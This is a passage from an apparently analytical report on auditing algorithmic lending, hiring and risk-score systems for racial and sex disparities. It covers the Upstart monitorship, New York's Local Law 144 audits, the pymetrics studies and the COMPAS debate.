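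Mistakes in these estimates distort the measured gap. In the example above, the current model's true approval rates are 60% for White applicants and 42% for Black applicants. Suppose a quarter of the applicants labelled Black are really White, and 5% of those labelled White are really Black. If the mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness, the auditor will measure approval rates of 59.1% for White applicants and 46.5% for Black applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.70.

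The method is more likely to mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly White areas. If they also have higher incomes and better approval rates, leaving them out can instead overstate the gap. Comparisons between candidate models are somewhat safer because each uses the same labels, but a search could still favour a model that mainly helps the Black applicants the method labels correctly. An auditor can check the estimates on mortgage records, where applicants have stated their race.

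For some groups the estimates are too poor to use. The audit of the lender Upstart, described below, left out Native American and multiracial applicants for this reason.

### How hard it is to find a better model

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy almost always exists. They base this on model multiplicity, which means that developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals. Some of those models will have smaller gaps between groups, so Black and colleagues want the law to require a reasonable search.

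*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines the limits of such searches and concludes that no purely numerical definition of an alternative is sufficient and that courts need a standard of reasonableness. The invented example shows why, since nothing in the data determines whether the tolerance should be 0.002 or 0.015.

Laufer and colleagues also identify mathematical and computational obstacles. According to Cen and colleagues' summary of the results, finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find it in a practical amount of time as the problem grows. An alternative may also be less discriminatory on the data the developer used to find it but not on other data. But Laufer and colleagues describe these limits as "weak" in a formal sense. The practical difficulty seems modest, because a claimant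 needs only a better model, which is much easier to find than the best one.

### An outsider with less data than the lender

A claimant who suspects that a better model exists may have no way to build it, because the lender has the loan records and can call its model and data trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose a way to estimate the Pareto frontier for the lender's model without training a model of that size.

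They measure predictive quality by the loss

L = −E[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

where f is the predicted probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The fairness gap is the difference between two groups' average predictions. Their main result is a formula for an upper bound on the lowest loss achievable at each size of gap. The number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of training examples, D, affect only one term of the formula. That term shrinks roughly in line with 1/N^α + 1/D^β, so a bigger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

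The claimant can therefore train small models with different fairness penalties, fit the formula's seven constants to the results, and calculate where the curve would be for a model as large as the lender's. If the lender's model is far above the curve, a better one probably exists. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and D. The lender would have to supply most of this, so the method reduces but does not remove the claimant's dependence on the lender.

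In lending, correcting for the amount of data may be more useful than correcting for model size, since many credit models take little computing power to train. An outsider with 5,000 loan records will usually get a less accurate model than a lender with 500,000, which could make every alternative the outsider trains look unacceptable. However, the experiments used only synthetic data and varied only model size, so they did not test the correction for data.

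The method also needs more work than Cen and colleagues suggest. They say that seven small models could be enough, but they used 100 penalty weights in their own experiments, with three runs at each. They describe the method as conservative, meaning that a model's true distance from the frontier is at least as large as the estimate. However, several curves fitted the same results well, and Cen and colleagues suggest that a claimant might choose one lying entirely below the observed points. This would make the lender's model look worse, and the true frontier may not be that low.

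Another gap is between average predictions and decisions. Two groups may have similar average risk scores but quite different approval rates at the lender's cut-off. This kind of evidence seems too indirect to decide a case alone. As a proposed fallback, a court might accept it as grounds for ordering the lender to disclose more.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a real search concerns Upstart, an American company that assesses personal loans for banks and investors using models whose inputs include the applicant's education. In February 2020, the advocacy group Student Borrower Protection Center reported that applicants from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as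 an independent monitor. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models.

Relman Colfax's *Third Report of the Independent Monitor* (2022) describes the search. The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, although its method could not detect proxies formed by combinations of inputs. It required a search whenever a gap in approval rates was statistically significant and had an impact ratio below 0.90, and the gap for Black applicants met both conditions. The monitor did not adjust the gap for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory substitute.

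The monitor's team tried many combinations of inputs and training settings. It ruled out models that created a significant new gap for another group or significantly worsened an existing one. It found an alternative that would probably have been viable, but Upstart had updated its model before the team finished. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the method to later versions.

#### How much accuracy to give up

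The two sides could not agree on the tolerance. Under regulators' guidance, a practice could be illegal if the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, and the monitor knew of no court decision in a comparable case.

Upstart measures a model's error in points. The monitor tested the existing model on five subsets of the data and found that the model's average error had a standard error of 10 points. It proposed accepting any alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's, reasoning that Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty by using the model. Upstart instead compares two models on the same subsets and tests whether the average difference in error is above zero.

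Some invented numbers show how these methods can disagree.

| Subset | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 476 | 6 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 507 | 7 |
| 4 | 510 | 516 | 6 |
| 5 | 530 | 536 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 506 | 6 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of 10, so the monitor would accept the alternative. Upstart would reject it because it is worse on every subset and the average difference between the two models has a standard error of only about 0.3.

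Upstart's method is better for establishing whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the loss of accuracy matters to the business, which the monitor was trying to determine. The monitor's tolerance is also a poor measure of that, because it depends on how the test is run. With 15 subsets, the tolerance would have been about 5 points instead of 10, although the monitor thought the smaller tolerance was too narrow and said the choice did not affect its results.

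The monitor also tested whether a loss of accuracy would persist on later loans. It trained a simplified version of the existing model and an alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. This is encouraging, but the test data were not entirely new, because the team had used data up to early 2021, including the test loans, to decide which inputs to remove.

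A tolerance expressed in money would be easier to defend, but the evidence on financial effects was mixed. Relman Colfax's *Fourth and Final Report of the Independent Monitor* (2024) says that possible alternatives would have had direct economic benefits for Upstart, but also effects on its lenders and investors that might indirectly harm it. Upstart argued that it depends on outside capital, which is very sensitive to accuracy. Upstart usually does not replace a model for an improvement of less than one point, so it would struggle to call a loss that small unacceptable. This practice offers little guidance on whether a loss of ten points would be acceptable.

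#### The result

The dispute ended in an impasse. Relman Colfax warned that lenders who demand equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, because they have already optimised the existing model for accuracy. Some lenders instead decide in advance how far their chosen measure may fall and consider any alternative within that limit.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger. But, citing operating costs, it planned to use its newest search technique only when the impact ratio fell below 0.80 or the model overpredicted default for the disadvantaged group. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce disparities. The monitor did not verify this, so it is unclear whether the audit led to more Black applicants receiving loans.

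National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes Upstart's reply that racial gaps in loan approval are "an industry-wide challenge" driven by decades of racial inequality, including in credit scores. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show whether Upstart could have used a better model.

### US rules at the end of 2026

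On 23 April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. It directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change.

The CFPB issued its final rule on 22 April 2026, removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

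At least two lawsuits challenge the CFPB rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed one in May. BLDS worked on the Upstart monitorship. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) says the two companies supply statistical analysis and software, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in October.

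The CFPB rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state law, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes. Mortgage lenders in every state therefore still have reason to search for less discriminatory models. Unsecured personal loans generally fall outside the Fair Housing Act, so whether a company offering them has reason to search now depends largely on where it lends. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

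In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that one input, the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college, had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

### The arguments of lenders and consumer advocates

The disagreement is partly about the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The CFPB now reads this as covering only intentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) responds that Congress, regulators and courts took the opposite view for fifty years. Lawyers at Ballard Spahr point out in their blog, Consumer Finance Monitor, that ECOA lacks the language that usually supports disparate-impact claims, and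 they think the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

Advocates also argue that a ban on intentional discrimination is too narrow. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites evidence that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to White applicants, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. This evidence is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that any particular lender had a better model available. The advocates' argument is stronger for algorithms, because a model can produce a large gap between groups without anyone intending it. Under the CFPB's reading, a lender with no discriminatory motive would not violate ECOA by declining to use a model it knew was equally accurate and had a smaller gap.

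Lenders object to the cost of testing and to the pressure they say it creates to take race into account. The Mortgage Bankers Association made both arguments in September 2026, when it sued to block a New Jersey rule adopted the previous December (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule lets claimants rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and does not require them to show a large or statistically meaningful gap. It argues that the safest response would be to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids in credit decisions.

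The strength of that objection depends on the search method. A lender that removes a weak predictor and applies the new model to everyone is not treating two applicants differently because of race. A fairness penalty is easier to challenge because race directly affects how the model is trained.

The association also says that in housing and home lending the New Jersey rule makes the business prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. If that is correct, the objection is strong. Lenders have the data and can search more easily than claimants, but they can't prove that nothing better exists, because no search can cover every possible model. The duty that Black and colleagues propose is more workable, since a lender can document a reasonable search.

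## Selection rates in hiring: published bias audits and vendor records

Upstart agreed to let an outside monitor examine its approval rates. Since July 2023, New York City law has required employers that use hiring software to publish audits with comparable figures. These audits and the records of the hiring software company pymetrics are among the few public sources on how screening software treats real applicants of different races and sexes.

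### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can choose the auditor and pay the fee.

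For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Gaps can be larger for the combinations. The tool selects 42.0% of Black men and 52.2% of White men, a ratio of 0.81. The lowest ratio in the example, 0.79, is for Native American women, but there are only 17 of them, and selecting eight instead of seven would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

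For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. That share is a poor guide when an employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the top 20 scorers are 16 men and four women, an employer that interviews only those 20 will invite 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

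The law sets no passing mark. According to the city's guidance, it does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

A tool can have impact ratios close to 1 and still fail to predict who can do the job. Choosing applicants by lottery, for example, would produce such ratios in a large sample. To learn whether a tool predicts job performance, an auditor needs to know how the people it selected performed and, ideally, how some of those it rejected would have performed.

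An impact ratio also does not show why selection rates differ between groups, and recruitment alone can change it. If an employer advertises widely to women and attracts many who are not qualified, the ratio for women will fall even though the tool has not changed.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, an auditing company that sells software for these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they accept that impact ratios are practical because they can be calculated without data on true outcomes. But they call the ratios misleading as the only measure of fairness, and point out that the ratios describe the tool's output without showing who received a job offer. An auditor has to follow applicants through the whole hiring process to learn that.

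### What employers published

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team, from the ACLU and several universities, searched for hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

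The reports often left out basic facts. Employers must state when they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find this date for 86% of the audits. For 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was used for, though the law does not require employers to disclose this.

About half the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. A low ratio may easily occur by chance, because one audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations) and some of the groups are tiny. Auditors also made mistakes or interpreted the rules differently. By definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did.

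#### Test data and pooled data

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. The city sets no standard for test data. Some auditors used a random number generator to score imaginary applicants. These scores contain no information about the tool, and they will usually give reassuring ratios because random scoring tends to select applicants from each group at similar rates.

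Real records have a different problem, which is that the rules let an auditor pool them from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own records, but these may be a small fraction of the total. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. All the duplicates they found came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. This may be legal, but a person applying to JetBlue can't tell from such an audit how JetBlue treats its applicants, especially if the employers set different cut-offs.

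The racial mix in some audits makes Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the data did not come from New York. They want the city to require local data from the previous 12 months. They also want regulators to rerun a small random sample of audited systems alongside the developers, because auditors depend on data from the company they are auditing.

#### Very small groups

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In New York, this will usually exclude Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who together are well under 1% of the population. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exemption. However, the auditor must still publish the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. The more serious problem is that a ratio based on a handful of people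 means little, so pooling several years of records for the same job would help more than abolishing the exemption.

### Applicants whose race is unknown

Applicants do not have to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, this information was missing for some applicants. In several audits, it was missing for far more applicants than had provided it.

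In a hypothetical audit, a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, so the impact ratio for B is 0.90. The tool also selects 20 of 100 applicants whose race is unrecorded. The auditor excludes these 100 people, as the rules require, but the true ratio depends on their race.

| The 100 people of unrecorded race | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
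|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50% | 45% | 0.90 (B) |
| 50 from each group, with 10 selected from each | 40% | 37% | 0.92 (B) |
| All from A | 35% | 45% | 0.78 (A) |
| All from B | 50% | 32.5% | 0.65 (B) |
| The 20 selected from A, the 80 rejected from B | 58% | 25% | 0.43 (B) |

The last row is very unlikely, but the published ratio of 0.90 cannot rule it out.

Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits. For each group in turn, they assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to it. Employers do not have to publish how many of these people the tool selected, so they allowed for any number from none to all. Under these assumptions, the ratio for B in the example could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.45, and 70% of the ratios in the real audits could be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the people with missing information had the same mix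 of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8.

The 70% figure assumes that all the missing people belong to one group, which is implausible, so it is best read as a measure of how little the audits prove. The second assumption is more realistic but could also be wrong, because people who expect discrimination may be more likely to withhold their race.

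Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report selection rates for people who did not give their demographic details. This would take almost no extra work. In the example, auditors would report that the tool selected 20% of people of unrecorded race and 47.5% of everyone else, which is a good reason to investigate. New York's ban on inferring race avoids the errors that such estimates introduce in lending audits, but it leaves many hiring audits inconclusive.

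### Employers who decide that the law does not cover them

The city's rules apply to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by a tool's score would therefore need an audit, while another that gives equal weight to the same tool's score and an interview would not. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply, and outsiders have no practical way to check that decision.

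In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices telling applicants about a tool. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask about any missed documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

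The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have sent their notices by email. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

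The employers that publish audits may also be unrepresentative. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report that contained ratios below 0.8, but its reason is not publicly known.

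An employer with a low ratio has a financial reason not to publish it. The penalty for not publishing is up to $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, but publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit that could cost much more. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general, and probably make them look better than they are.

### Three audits of one vendor

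Pymetrics sold employers a screening system based on online games, which measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1. Under the company's standard method, a score above 0.5 meant "recommend".

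Three teams audited these models and reached different conclusions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first two audits and reports the third.

In 2021, pymetrics funded an inspection by university researchers, who published the results with company staff. The researchers examined seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

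In 2023, the company's own researchers published selection rates for all applications combined. They found no gap between groups large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

Bommasani and colleagues then obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information before publication, but not veto or change the findings. The pooled results again looked acceptable. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people, so the lowest rate was 0.90 times the highest.

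The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact on a group when its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
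| Asian | 883 | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The affected positions attracted many applicants, so a tenth of the positions received a quarter of Black people's applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian people's applications to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group's, they would have recommended 11,513 more from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people. The researchers found adverse impact by sex much less often, on women in 1.75% of positions and on men in 0.1%.

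Comparing each group with the group that had the highest selection rate exaggerates gaps somewhat, because the top rate among several noisy ones is often high by luck. But luck would affect White applicants too, and only four positions showed adverse impact on them. The pattern for Black and Asian applicants is therefore hard to explain as noise.

Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which excluded about half of the 1,746 positions. Only 40% of all applicants had reported their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the affected applications, which seems right. The true share of affected positions could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because the excluded positions may differ from those tested.

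#### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants from groups A and B for two jobs.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 (B) |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.57 (A) |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a large gap, but the gaps cancel out when pooled, giving a ratio of 1. An applicant from group B who is rejected for the job that favours A gets no benefit from the other job's preference for B. Much the same happened in Kline and colleagues' field experiment when they pooled employers that favoured men with others that favoured women.

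Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose one job selects 80% of applicants from both groups A and B, and another selects 20% of both. If 150 people from A and 50 from B apply for the first job, and 50 from A and 150 from B apply for the second, the pooled rates are 65% for A and 35% for B. The resulting ratio of 0.54 is due entirely to which job people applied for.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, as federal guidelines already do. They note that New York's worked example appears to merge records from several employers. But many positions have too few applicants for a precise result, so an auditor can publish the figures for each position with margins of error, alongside the pooled ratio.

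#### Why the three audits disagree

The audits are compatible because they measured different things. The 2021 inspection checked how pymetrics built its models. A model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data and still produce a gap in selection rates among later applicants for a particular job. The inspectors also examined few models. If 10.6% of the tested positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, there would be a 46% chance that a random sample of seven included none of those positions.

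The company's own analysis reported the total accurately, but the total was the wrong number for detecting discrimination by an individual employer. Only the third team had both the records for each position and the freedom to publish its findings. Its results do not establish that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the models predicted job performance, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally good alternative with smaller gaps.

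They also did not know what employers did with the recommendations. They assumed that applicants without one were very likely to be rejected, since each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average. This assumption is reasonable, but some recruiters may have looked further down the list.

### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

An applicant who is rejected by one employer and tries another may not get a new assessment if both use the same vendor. pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for later applications within 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company, so anyone who applied within that time to two positions that shared a model would get exactly the same score.

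Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions, and 4% of those who applied to ten, were not recommended for any of them. The second figure represents about 21 people, because only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. About 84% of applicants applied to only one.

To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers compared them with a baseline in which each decision is independent. The chance that k positions all reject an applicant is then

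(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where s₁ is the share of applicants recommended for the first position, and so on. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. If every position had that rate, four independent decisions would all go against 0.418⁴, or about 3%, of applicants, and ten would go against about 0.02%. The researchers used each position's actual rate, and found more repeated rejection than the baseline predicted for every number of applications.

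Bommasani and colleagues then applied the same method to data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment, where many employers made the decisions. The baseline accurately predicted the rate of repeated rejection in that data. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team invented its applicants and made their résumés about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs they apply for. If some people are poor candidates for most of these jobs, employers working independently would also reject them repeatedly. The study of real applicants didn't measure their ability, so it can't distinguish this explanation from the effect of sharing a vendor. A stronger test would follow the same people as they apply to employers that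 use different vendors.

The researchers also ran a simulation to test whether any applicant would be rejected for every job. They scored 939 applicants with each of 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, a person needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, a person would have needed only ten.

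An ordinary bias audit cannot detect when a vendor's models repeatedly reject the same people, even if it covers each position separately. It compares selection rates between groups, and the rejected people may come from every group. To find them, an auditor needs records that link each person's applications to different employers, and usually only the vendor has these records.

### Enforcement in New York

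The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. The public can report an employer that has not obtained an audit, published the results or given notice, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said that the department had not received many complaints.

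New York's State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's information line, never reached the department. This helps explain the lack of complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

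The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. The comparison does not cover employers that should have published an audit and did not.

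The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits, and accepted another in part. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. This is the weakest part of its response, because applicants seldom know which software has assessed them and so are badly placed to report a missing audit. Timko and Schmidt, who describe the reply, work for DCI, which sells audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

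The department has since become more assertive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (Gibson Dunn, 2026, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its early priorities include algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement could produce more audits with fewer errors, but it would not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, because Local Law 144 does not forbid that.

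### Evidence from a lawsuit

Litigation is another way to get a vendor's records. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley, who applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In July 2024, the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, which could make a vendor directly liable for discrimination. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

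Neither ruling establishes that the software discriminated. They matter for auditing because a claimant who gets this far can ask the court to order disclosure of records from many employers and documents about how the software works. The case also covers age and disability, which New York's audits omit. But lawsuits take years, and if the parties settle or keep the records confidential, other applicants will learn very little.

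## Recorded outcomes in policing and hospitals

The hiring audits measured selection rates. When an institution also records what happened to people after its decisions, an auditor can count errors as in a benchmark, but on real cases the system handled. The auditor collects the system's original predictions, chooses an outcome and a follow-up period, links each prediction to the person's later records, and compares errors overall and by group. Most disputes about the results concern the choice of outcome or people whose outcomes nobody could observe.

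### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known audit of this kind is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica's journalists obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They matched defendants to criminal records by name and date of birth, with errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. They counted defendants as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. Any score above 4, which Northpointe labels medium or high, counted as a prediction of reoffending.

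| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a medium or high score. White defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black ones to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

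Northpointe, the developer, since renamed equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. It preferred to compare positive predictive values, which were similar for the two groups. In a separate reply, Flores and colleagues showed that the score was also calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

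The processing error in ProPublica's file does not explain the disagreement. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that it had little effect on false positive and false negative rates. Each rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders, so the extra reoffenders in the file barely change it. The error does inflate the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. With the corrected reoffending rate of about 36% and the same error rates, that share would be about 52% for all defendants, compared with the 61% ProPublica reported.

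### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are linked by a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

where FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and p is the group's share of true cases. To derive it, note that false positives make up FPR × (1 − p) of the group and true positives make up sensitivity × p. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, which is (1 − PPV)/PPV.

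The formula explains the earlier hiring example, in which a screen with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups had a positive predictive value of 0.78 in the first group and 0.47 in the second. Half the people in the first group were true cases, compared with a fifth in the second, so p/(1 − p) is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. To match the first group's predictive value without changing sensitivity, the developer would have to cut the second group's false positive rate to 0.05, a quarter of the first group's rate.

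The same constraint applied in Broward County. The score identified 72% of Black reoffenders. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to 23% while keeping their positive predictive value at 63% would have cut that share to 38%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result. They considered three conditions:

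- the score is calibrated within each group;
- people who turn out to be true cases have the same average score in both groups;
- people who do not turn out to be true cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A score can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions is nearly true. The theorem applies to any method of estimating risk, including a judge's own assessment, so abandoning software would not remove the conflict.

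### What the theorem settles

The theorem supports Northpointe on one point. A gap in error rates doesn't by itself show that a developer built a score badly, because a calibrated but imperfect score will generally have such gaps when base rates differ.

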